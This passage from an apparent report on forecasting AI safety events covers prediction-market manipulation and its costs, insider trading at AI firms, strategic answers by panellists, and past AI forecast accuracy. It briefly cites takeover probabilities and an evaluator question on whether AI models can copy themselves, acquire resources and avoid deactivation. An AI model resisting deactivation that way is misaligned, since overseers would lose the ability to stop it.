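Each of these four differences is uncertain on its own, and the researchers could not assign them at random, but all are in the direction their model predicted. Even in the quarter of markets with the most traders, an average of 56 per market, only 37% of the gap had closed after a week.

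The model also helps to explain why the pushes lasted. In one simulation, eleven traders have 100 units each and beliefs spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and an outsider pushes the price from 50% to 55%. The price eventually falls only about 40% of the way back, although no trader has changed their mind. The outsider's bet stays in the market, and traders who dislike risk and have limited money offset only part of it. If they also treat the price as evidence, they correct it less, and if they trust it completely, they don't correct it at all. A second forecast on Metaculus helped, probably because it gave traders something besides the price to go by.

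By contrast, when traders all start with the same belief, it is hard to manipulate the market price. AI safety specialists who have read the same reports may therefore resist a manipulator quite well, while keeping the price close to a mistaken estimate that they share.

The result also held with real money, so play money was not the main reason for it. Manifold briefly ran markets in a currency that users could exchange for dollars at about one to one, and Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 of them, moving prices up or down by four points. The average bet cost $15.72 and the largest $175. On every day they recorded, prices were higher in the markets they had pushed up than in those they had pushed down. The gap shrank faster than in the first experiment, but these markets were also busier. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, 43% of the gap closed in the real-money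 markets and 51% in the play-money ones.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about rare events, because its cost limit excluded many markets with prices near 0% or 100%. But raising a price near 0% is not much more expensive than raising one near 50%. In a Manifold pool that opened at 50% with 100 shares of each kind, raising the price from 50% to 55% costs about 11 units. Raising it from 2% to 7% costs about 13 and makes the event look three and a half times as likely.

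### Why a bigger push may fade faster

Earlier tests had been more reassuring. In an experiment published in 1998, Colin Camerer placed bets on randomly chosen racehorses and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. Their effect on the odds disappeared within roughly 20 minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi point out that a race's result is soon known, and that races are so frequent that racegoers probably agree on what the odds should be. Camerer also withdrew his bets, whereas Rasooly and Rozzi left theirs in the market.

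Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried a much cruder manipulation on Manifold. With permission from the company's chief executive, Austin Chen, he bet 200 units on a market about whether Chen would be involved in a scandal. The price jumped from 4% to 95% but was back at 4% forty minutes later.

A push that large is easy to notice and profitable to reverse. In an LMSR market with b = 100, a trader who is sure that 4% was right expects to gain about $271 by moving the price back from 95%. If the manipulator had stopped at 9%, the expected gain would be less than $2. A price of 95% also looks absurd to anyone who reads the question, while 9% could easily be an honest opinion. Alexander noted that a real attacker might make several small bets. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that their own result understates the danger for the same reason, since they made only one bet in each market and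 always moved the price by the same amount. They expect the effects of very large pushes to be less persistent because such pushes aren't credible, but they did not test this.

A market with more money in it can still be distorted. Pushing the price costs more, but so does correcting it, and other traders may take a $50,000 bet more seriously than a $50 one. Rasooly and Rozzi's model therefore predicts that a push of a given size would last longer in a very large market.

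### The price of a headline

Someone who wants to influence a decision may need the false price for only a few hours. In March 2026, a Polymarket contract on whether Anthropic would reach a valuation of at least $500 billion stood at 90%. Moving it to 75% would have taken $59 counting only the offers on one side of the order book, or about $370 counting both sides. Astral Codex Ten had quoted this market to tens of thousands of readers earlier that month.

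A manipulator who spends $59 should expect to lose less than $36 of it. The money would buy NO contracts at between 10 and 25 cents each, and if 90% was the right price, each contract was worth 10 cents.

Holding a false price is harder than creating one. At one point $500 would have pushed a Kalshi contract on colonising Mars by 2050 to 85%, but keeping it there would have meant buying from everyone who wanted to sell at that price. Averaging the price over a week or two guards against short-lived pushes. It would have removed nearly all of Alexander's effect, but very little of Rasooly and Rozzi's.

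Hanson cites laboratory markets in which manipulators failed to make prices less accurate. But in other laboratory markets, manipulators who had plenty of money and whose only aim was to distort prices destroyed the information in them and misled the people using them to forecast.

### People who already know

Hana moves the price away from the truth, whereas an employee who buys YES contracts because they know a disclosure is coming moves it closer. That is why Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, used to speak warmly of insiders. But the employee's company loses control of its secret, and the people on the other side of the trade lose money.

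OpenAI dismissed an employee who had used confidential information to bet on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. The data firm Unusual Whales had flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, on events such as the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser, 13 new accounts bet a total of $309,486 on the launch date. This pattern is suspicious, but it doesn't prove who owned the accounts.

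In May 2026, US prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with betting on the company's list of the year's most-searched people before it was public. Mondaq's *DOJ And CFTC Bring New Insider Trading Cases In Prediction Markets* reports bets of about $2.7 million and a profit of $1.2 million. The engineer allegedly changed his bets as the internal figures changed. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data* quotes Google as saying he found the material with a tool open to all employees. If safety test results circulate as widely inside a developer, hundreds of people could trade on them.

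On 23 March 2026, Polymarket banned trading on information that the trader has a duty to keep confidential, even if it arrives second-hand, and trading by people who can influence the outcome (Venable, *Kalshi and Polymarket Move to Curb Insider Trading Amid Regulatory Scrutiny*, 2026). The changes cover its offshore site, where most of its trading happens, as well as its regulated US exchange (Bloomberg Law, *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows*, 2026). From 29 January 2027, the US regulator will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities (Tupikova, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, 2026), which should make accounts like the 13 new ones easier to trace.

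Employers differ in how far they restrict their staff's trading on prediction markets. Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* reports that OpenAI bars only trades in which inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, while the gun maker Smith & Wesson bars its staff from any position connected to the company. Smith & Wesson's rule is easier to enforce, because nobody has to prove what the employee knew. AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports that Apple also restricted its employees' use of these markets in November.

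In thin safety markets, these rules may matter less than the small stakes. In Hana's market, a colleague who was certain of a disclosure could make at most $161 by pushing the price from 20% to 100%. Few people would risk their job for that. If insiders don't trade, the price reflects only what outsiders know, so a low price is not evidence that the company's staff are unworried.

The possibility that insiders are trading also helps manipulators. After the OpenAI story, traders who see a new account bet heavily on a break-in have good reason to think it belongs to an employee. They may follow the bet instead of trading against it, and in Rasooly and Rozzi's model, manipulation lasts longest when traders do this.

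### People who can change the answer

Some traders can influence the outcome they are betting on. *Prediction markets can be manipulative with shorter trading horizons, study finds* (Bulusu, 2026) describes research from Stanford and Singapore Management University on Polymarket contracts that pay according to bitcoin's price over five minutes. The researchers found odd movements in bitcoin's price when the contracts settled, and concluded that traders were moving the price to win their bets.

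Many AI safety events would be easier to influence than the price of bitcoin. The employee who decides when to publish an incident report can move a disclosure from December to January, and so determine the outcome of a market that closes at the end of the year. An engineer who sets up a test environment could leave an internet connection open. The reward is small in a thin market, for the same reason that an insider's is, but an employee who would rather publish in January anyway needs little encouragement. Attracting more money to make a market more accurate also makes such interference more profitable.

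An organiser can reduce the risk by asking about things that no single person controls. For example, the question "Will any of four companies disclose a break-in that happened before July?" is harder to influence than a question about one company's announcement in a given week.

The person who settles a market can influence its outcome. On Manifold, most creators settle their own markets, so a creator who has also bet may be deciding whether her own bet wins. Traders may pressure even an honest creator over whether a company's statement that it is "investigating unusual activity" counts as confirming a break-in. The company can also influence the decision through its choice of words. If traders expect the settler to give in, the price becomes a forecast of the settler's decision rather than of the event. The safest arrangement is to appoint a settler who has no bets in the market and no job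 at the companies concerned, and to publish examples of what would and would not count before trading opens.

### Panels have their own Hana

A panellist doesn't need $139 to distort a forecast. She only has to type a different number. Take a panel of ten in which everyone believes that the probability of a break-in is 5%. Nine of them say so. The table shows what happens when the tenth doesn't, and how much worse she should expect her own score to be, given what she believes:

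| Tenth answer | Mean | Geometric mean of the odds | Median | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 4.5% | 3.4% | 5% | 0.002 | 0.15 |
| 90% | 13.5% | 8.1% | 5% | 0.72 | 1.99 |

Exaggerating the danger shifts the panel's mean a lot, but it heavily penalizes a panellist whose answers are scored. Understating the danger carries almost no penalty under the Brier score, even though that score is proper. The logarithmic score penalizes understatement more, which is another reason to use it when events are rare. If nobody will score the answers, as with most questions about distant or conditional events, neither kind of dishonesty is penalized.

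A single panelist who answers strategically has little effect on the median, as with any single outlier. The choice of formula matters more when several panelists answer strategically. If three of the ten work for developers and all say 0.1%, the mean falls to 3.5% and the geometric mean to 1.6%, while the median stays at 5%.

A small shift in the panel's average can change a decision that depends on a threshold. Suppose a company has promised to delay a model if the average is 5% or more, and the honest average would be 5.4%. A member who believes 6% can answer 1% instead, and the average drops to 4.9%. The organiser can make this harder by not telling the panel where the threshold is, or by letting the decision depend on the spread of answers as well as their average.

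Prizes can create a similar problem among people who have no stake in the outcome. Suppose the best score on a question wins the whole prize, and nine panellists have said 5%. If a tenth also believes 5% and says so, she splits the prize ten ways. If she says 4%, she wins it alone whenever the event doesn't happen, which she thinks is 95% likely. She has less to gain from misreporting one answer when the prize depends on many questions, but paying each person according to her own score removes the problem.

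Excluding everyone with a conflict of interest would be a poor solution, since many of the people who understand developers' tests work for developers. Safety researchers can have conflicts too, if their funding depends on how dangerous AI seems. It might be better to let company staff present evidence and answer questions during the discussion, but leave their probabilities out of the average. The organiser could also publish the forecast with and without those probabilities.

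### The loudest member and the guest list

A dominant member can distort the forecast without any dishonesty. If nine experts start at 5% and a famous colleague starts at 40%, the average is 8.5%. If the nine each move a quarter of the way towards her during the discussion, the average rises to 16.4%, as if her original forecast had about a third of the weight instead of a tenth. The median protected the panel against a strategist, but here it rises from 5% to 13.75% because all nine have moved.

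If she had evidence that the others lacked, the discussion worked as intended. If they were only deferring to her reputation, they made the same mistake as traders who take a manipulator's price for information. The IDEA protocol's code names help, although people in a small field may recognise one another's arguments. The organiser should keep the private first-round answers and check whether the group converged on one person's answer. If it did, and the written reasons contain no new evidence, the first-round average may be the better forecast.

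The organiser often has the most influence, because they choose the panel. McCaslin and colleagues' sceptical superforecasters gave an average probability of 0.25% for human extinction from AI, while their worried experts averaged 16.8%. A panel of eight typical sceptics and two typical worried experts would average about 3.6%. A panel of two sceptics and eight worried experts would average 13.5%. Every member could be honest, and no formula or discussion rule would reveal that anything was wrong.

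Who agrees to take part can also skew a panel. Most of the specialists invited to the ransomware panel did not take part, and people who think a risk is negligible may be less willing to spend weeks estimating it. Organisers can at least write down their selection criteria before inviting anyone, and report how many people declined and what kinds of employer they work for. A developer whose own models are the subject could let someone else choose whom to invite.

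### When suspicion is enough

Precautions like these matter even if nobody tries to cheat. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, ran experiments in which managers could base decisions on market prices. When manipulators were present, the managers underused the information that prices still contained. When managers suspected manipulators but there were none, they also trusted the market less and chose worse policies.

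A rival who dislikes a forecast therefore doesn't have to spend even $59 to move it. Pointing out that someone could have moved it may be enough to make a regulator ignore a sound price. The same probably applies to a panel that includes company employees. To answer a specific accusation, an organiser needs records of who traded or answered, when they did so, what interests they had, and how the forecast changes without their trades or answers.

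## How well have experts and forecasters predicted AI developments?

A panel whose members are all honest can still be badly wrong if they all make the same mistake. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 experts and superforecasters were given 172 questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons and climate change. By mid-2025, 38 had resolved. Four of those were about how well AI would do in tests and competitions, and the participants underestimated it on all four. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability each group gave to the outcome that occurred. For a test score, this is presumably the probability of a score at least that high.

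| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A calibrated forecaster would average about 50% in this table, not 100%, because half of all results should turn out better than the forecaster's median. The superforecasters fell far short of that. If the four results had been independent, a calibrated group would have done this badly only about once in 600 times. But progress in language models drove all four, so they may amount to a single surprise, to which the experts gave about a one in four chance and the superforecasters about one in ten.

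In July 2022, while the tournament was still running, a model called Minerva raised the best score on MATH from 7% to 50%. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, reports that in the first round the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance to a score above 55% in 2024. They raised their forecasts in the second round, but the best score had already reached 69.6% by June 2023. One participant commented that they had declined to forecast MMLU because they knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. A small panel may have the same problem, since the members who could correct the others may not be free to answer.

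Across all 38 questions, the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts. Using the median couldn't help much with the Olympiad, because a median reaches 50% only if at least half the group forecasts 50% or more. The medians were still no more accurate than a simple formula that extended existing trends.

The participants were too optimistic about some technologies outside AI. They expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as the machines actually did, and they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost about half its actual price. Across all subjects, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and their accuracy on these questions had no clear link with their views on long-run risks.

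### Is a Brier score of 0.207 near chance?

Metaculus has a larger set of settled AI questions, but people disagree about how accurate its forecasts on them were. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* (2023) gives a Brier score of 0.237 for the site's AI category, against 0.126 for all questions, and describes the AI forecasts as close to random. Forecasting 50% on every question would score 0.25. Metaculus replied that the category covered only some of its AI questions. On all 64 settled yes/no questions about AI, the median community forecast scored 0.207. A second forecast, which gives more weight to people with good records and moves the result closer to 0% or 100%, scored 0.182.

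The disagreement is partly about how to interpret the score. *Metaculus' predictions are much better than low-information priors* gives the crowd's score on AI questions as 0.210 and equates it to saying 54.2% for every event that happens and 45.8% for every event that doesn't. That comparison makes the crowd seem to know almost nothing, although a calibrated forecaster who always says either 30% or 70% gets the same score and is on the right side of 50% seven times out of ten.

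The crowd's probabilities were roughly right as a set, but many were too close to 50% to be of much use, a milder version of Ann's problem in the first section. Calibration therefore doesn't seem to have been the main weakness. The earlier *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions* found a score of 0.2027, when perfectly calibrated forecasters giving the same probabilities would have expected 0.2032. Metaculus also calculated that a perfectly calibrated crowd would score worse than 0.207 on its 64 questions nearly a quarter of the time.

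Comparing the score with 0.25 also overstates the crowd's skill. In the set behind the "close to random" claim, 36.5% of the events happened. A constant forecast of 36.5% would have scored 0.232, slightly better than the crowd's 0.237, though nobody knew that rate in advance. If the rate was similar in the larger set, a score of 0.207 is about 11% better than a constant forecast at that rate.

Forecasters did better on questions about quantities. Metaculus scored 88 of these questions with a measure that averages the Brier score over every possible threshold. The crowd scored 0.096, against 0.172 for a forecast that spread probability evenly over the whole range. On these questions, the extremised forecast scored 0.103, slightly worse than the plain median.

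Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reported less encouraging results on 69 settled questions from a tournament with prize money. About 70% of the forecasts beat one that spread probability evenly over the possible answers, but the average score was well below Metaculus's average for numerical questions. Forecasters underestimated AI's scores on benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers, so the full set showed no overall bias. Forecasts were no more accurate on questions with 100 forecasters than on those with 25. In an earlier series, a mix of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts scored much better on numerical questions, but only 11 of those questions had settled, and they may have been easier.

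### A virology test, years ahead of schedule

Underestimating AI's abilities can also make an estimate of harm out of date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top forecasters when they expected AI to reach various abilities. Most expected it to be after 2030 before AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

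The median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the virologists. By the rule for conditional trees, anyone who gave both answers could have given AI at most a 20% chance (0.3 divided by 1.5) of matching them by the date in the question. Once AI had done so, the 1.5% estimate applied, and a regulator who had recorded only the 0.3% would have been using a fifth of the experts' own figure.

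Nobody can check the 1.5% estimate the way researchers checked the virology forecast, and it also depends on what governments and companies do. In a related scenario where AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert thought safeguards would cut the risk from 1.25% to 0.4%. An organiser who asks for conditional answers can at least use the relevant one once its condition is met, without reconvening the panel.

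### Forecasting one year ahead

A survey that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 had better results. Its 421 respondents, mostly people early in their careers in AI, forecast where things would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes:

| Question | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
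|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 is a strong human solution) | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
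| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The two starting figures for software and mathematics reflect OpenAI's announcement of o3 while the survey was open. Before the end of 2024, o3 had already beaten the median FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 among people who answered before the announcement. Much of the success on this question therefore came from people who answered a few weeks later. A panel can reopen its questions after such an announcement.

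Bad background data may have contributed to the miss on Cybench. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) explains that the survey gave 35% as the best score because the organisers didn't know that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The revenue figure was also months old. Epoch AI estimates the correct starting figure at about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion.

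A much smaller group did about as well on FrontierMath. The 22 forecasters on the Metaculus question *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* had a final estimate of 42.4%, although they could keep updating it as results came in.

### The past 18 months

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, people in industry and superforecasters, as well as members of the public. Its questions mostly run to 2030 or 2040, but some early results are in:

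| Question | Median forecast | What has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Experts: 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5 hours | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| AI solves, or substantially helps to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 | Experts: 60% | OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026 |

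The programming result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, where a reader's comment makes it look less dramatic. The set had only 15 problems, and the new model solved five. The four best earlier models had solved just one each, but together they had solved three.

METR, an outside evaluator, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. When the survey in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) opened on 20 April, the best model managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The experts forecast 3.4 hours for the end of the year, which implied a doubling about every seven months. METR's next measurement, 18 days later, was already more than double. The question doesn't settle until the end of December, but the forecasts look too low.

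In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), experts gave a 60% chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, which was on the right side of 50%. But if they had spread that probability evenly over the years to 2040, they would have given about 4% to a solution in the first year. More than 1,000 AI researchers were further off in December 2024, when their median date for AI solving a problem of this kind was about 2054.

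*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) cites that survey in a review of 18 months of forecasts. It concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, a LEAP panellist, expected a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most forecasts, but AI reached 94% in September.

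Todd chose which forecasts to review, and many of them depend on the same few models, so the review is better evidence of the error's direction than of its size. Todd attributes the error to uncertainty in early 2025 about whether a recent acceleration would last, which led many of the forecasts to fall between the old trend and the new one. The new trend continued.

Some forecasts overestimated the pace of AI progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI research speeding up until it produced superintelligence within about three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. For example, AI reached 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, while the scenario had predicted 85%.

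### Few settled forecasts of incidents

Nearly all of this evidence is about what AI can do or how much money it earns. An AI safety event also depends on how people use the systems, what precautions they take and what companies disclose. None of the settled questions above was about whether an AI agent would break into another organisation's systems.

The questions closest to AI safety events are four from the 2025 survey about whether OpenAI would report higher risk levels for its models. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a higher reported level for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and 40% for persuasion. The first three happened. OpenAI dropped the persuasion category in April 2025, so nobody could resolve the fourth question.

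The same change nearly removed the third question, on chemical and biological risks. In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues expected to leave it unsettled because OpenAI now tracked those risks differently, but Epoch AI counted it as a "yes" in a later table. There are so few questions that this decision turns a good record into a poor one. The median forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.14 without the question and 0.26 with it, which is slightly worse than always forecasting 50%.

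Many respondents reasoned that AI would struggle to invent new biological threats, and Epoch AI agrees that it probably hasn't invented any. But they overlooked that a model could also reach the higher level by giving substantial help to people with only basic training. Some also expected OpenAI to avoid reporting bad news about its own models, but it reported the higher level.

AI's wider social effects have often been smaller than forecasters expected. Respondents overestimated public concern about technology by a factor of about three. But according to Todd, most forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Some Metaculus questions cover AI laws and export bans, but Metaculus doesn't score them separately in its analysis.

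Better test scores may also lead to less practical change than they suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. The argument is based on data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. If Naam is right, a panel that predicts next year's benchmarks perfectly could still overestimate how many incidents will occur that depend on AI working unaided for days. But incidents that come from simple mistakes, like the misconfigured connection behind Anthropic's break-ins, need much less ability.

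### Should a panel correct for past underestimation?

There is a good case for adjusting benchmark forecasts upward by some amount. Forecasts of benchmark performance were too low in Steinhardt's first round in 2022, the persuasion tournament, the prize tournament on Metaculus and LEAP's early results. These groups of forecasters overlap, but they made their forecasts at different times and about different tests.

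A fixed upward adjustment would be a crude correction. Raising every forecast in the 2025 survey substantially would have improved those for Cybench, OSWorld and revenue, but it would have made two nearly perfect forecasts less accurate and worsened those for SWE-bench and public concern, which were already too high. Forecasters also learn from their mistakes. Todd, for example, says that by the end of 2025 he had corrected his main ones and that his forecasts improved. The superforecasters, who were more sceptical than the experts in 2022, now expect AI to complete eight-hour tasks reliably by 2028, two years before the experts do. A correction based on 2022 could therefore overcorrect a forecast made in 2026, because the forecaster may have already adjusted for the same errors.

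An organiser could instead start from the trend, which the tournament's participants failed to beat. If AI can complete two-hour tasks and that length has been doubling every six months, the trend implies eight-hour tasks in a year. A panellist who answers four hours is predicting that progress will slow to half its pace, and should have a reason. Todd warns that people often extend trends in the wrong units. On some benchmarks, going from 10% to 20% is as big a step as going from 2% to 4%, so someone who expects each step to add two percentage points will guess far too low.

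For an AI safety event, the correction should apply only to the part of the forecast that concerns ability. Suppose a panel thinks there is a 30% chance that AI agents will be able to break into well-defended networks unaided by June. It puts the chance of a disclosed break-in next year at 10% if they can and 1% if they can't:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 1% = 3.7%.

If the organiser raises the 30% to 60% based on past results, the forecast rises to 6.4%. Doubling the final forecast instead would give 7.4%, but the organiser would then be assuming that the panel also underestimates how often a capable AI causes an incident. The settled questions don't show whether panels overestimate or underestimate that rate.

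## Can a small group give a usable probability for a rare or catastrophic event?

Suppose a panel has given 10% to each of a long list of AI safety events, and a regulator suspects that the true rate is 20%. Waiting for settlement and counting will show who is right, but it takes about 85 questions. With that many, the regulator has an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 20%, and only a 5% chance of a false alarm if the panel is right:

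n = [(1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9) + 0.84 × √(0.2 × 0.8)) / (0.2 − 0.1)]² ≈ 85.

The square roots measure how much a single yes/no outcome varies at each rate, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on the bell curve that correspond to the 5% and the 80%. For rarer events the same formula gives much larger numbers:

| Panel says | True rate | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 85 |
| 1% | 2% | 980 |
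| 0.1% | 0.2% | 9,900 |

Ten experts' answers to the same question count as one test, because there is only one outcome. A panel that assigns a 10% probability to each of twenty events a year would therefore need more than four years to accumulate 85 tests, and AI in the fourth year may be very different from AI in the first.

A run of questions with no event is weak evidence that the event is rare. If nothing happens in n questions, the true rate p could still be as high as about 3/n, because the chance of seeing no events, (1 − p)^n, only falls to 5% at roughly that rate. Twenty questions without an event rule out rates above about 15%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300.

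Scoring the forecasts doesn't solve this problem. A forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is 5% should expect a Brier score only 0.0016 worse than an accurate forecaster's (0.0491 against 0.0475). Over 20 such questions, there is a 36% chance that none of the events happens, in which case she gets the better score. The same would be true under any strictly proper scoring rule, because the lower forecast always scores better when the event doesn't happen.

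All these numbers assume that the questions are independent, but AI questions rarely are. One flaw in a widely used tool could cause break-ins at five companies in the same month. The formula for correlated experts also applies to correlated outcomes. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.1, 85 questions are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of questions would be worth 85 independent ones. Even a correlation of 0.01 would raise the number of questions needed from 85 to about 560.

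### What panels have said

No panel has a record like this for AI catastrophes, but several groups have given probabilities anyway. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a LEAP survey that closed in June 2026. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the Delphi study, asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk in late 2025. Hadshar and the institute reported the AI risk forecasts from the 2022 persuasion tournament. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with strong records, published estimates in 2022.

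| Group | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP superforecasters | AI-driven event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 | 70% |
| LEAP experts | Same | 62% |
| LEAP's public sample | Same | 35% |
| Delphi experts | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030, such as over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses | 21.5% |
| Tournament's AI experts | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 12% |
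| Tournament's superforecasters | Same | 2.13% |
| Tournament's AI experts | Human extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| Tournament's superforecasters | Same | 0.38% |
| Samotsvety | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | 25% |

The superforecasters in LEAP thought a smaller disaster slightly more likely than the experts did, but those in the tournament thought extinction only about one-eighth as likely as the experts did. The surveys were four years apart and used different panels, but the pattern suggests that people disagree less about whether AI will do serious harm than about how severe the harm could be.

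Some of the LEAP and Delphi estimates are hard to reconcile. LEAP's experts gave a one in four chance that the harm event, if it happens at all, will happen by 2031. Multiplying that by their 62% probability for the event gives about 16%. The Delphi experts gave a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from just one of their 24 risks, although their threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. Part of the explanation may be that the Delphi study also counted intangible harms, such as a global collapse of democracy. It reported means, which a few very high answers can raise, while LEAP reported medians. The Delphi experts also rated only the risks they specialise in, which are probably the ones that worry them most. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk.

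The Delphi experts put the probability of catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if organisations and governments add no new precautions. Treating those 18 risks as independent gives a probability of at least 85% that one or more will cause a catastrophe by 2030. The researchers warn against this calculation because the catastrophes are likely to be correlated, and they didn't ask the experts for a combined probability. They also describe the figures as summaries of what experts believe, not as calibrated frequencies.

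Samotsvety's 25% combines eleven answers that ranged from 3% to 91.5%. The group dropped the highest and lowest and took the geometric mean of the odds of the rest. Five members had not been closely involved in effective altruism, a movement that gives AI risk high priority, before joining the group. Their combined estimate was 14%. So a good forecasting record doesn't by itself lead people to the tournament superforecasters' low figures. The two questions aren't quite the same, though, because a takeover need not mean extinction.

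Estimates also depend on how fast people expect AI to advance. LEAP's median expert put the chance of AI killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress until 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For a catastrophe by 2030, the figures were 0.08% and 1%. If the organiser doesn't say which rate of progress to assume, experts may assume different ones and so answer different questions.

### Eight weeks of argument

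In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute investigated why estimates of AI risk differ so much. It brought together eleven sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. They read background material, talked on video calls and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

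Over the project, the sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates gave a reason from outside the project. They said governments and the public had started to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, the institute's research director, says he thinks the participants understood one another's arguments by the end, and he sees no evidence that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement. He had hoped that the groups disagreed about something observable in the next few years. The best question they found for 2030 was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI models can copy themselves,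 acquire resources and avoid deactivation, but even this would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. The sceptics gave it about a 1% chance of happening, and said they would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold if it did.

The sceptics and the worried group agreed on more than you would expect from their headline figures, and much of their dispute was about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI will outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of very bad outcomes, the sceptics said 30% and the worried group said 40%.

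*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate and rewards for good arguments in the 2022 tournament also left both sides' views largely unchanged. The AI experts' median probability of extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. This roughly halved the gap in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high.

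The true probability may not lie between the two groups' estimates, so splitting the difference won't necessarily give a better one. Karger points out that both groups may be unusual samples. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join the tournament because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce those risks to take part.

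### Two per cent or one in 30 million

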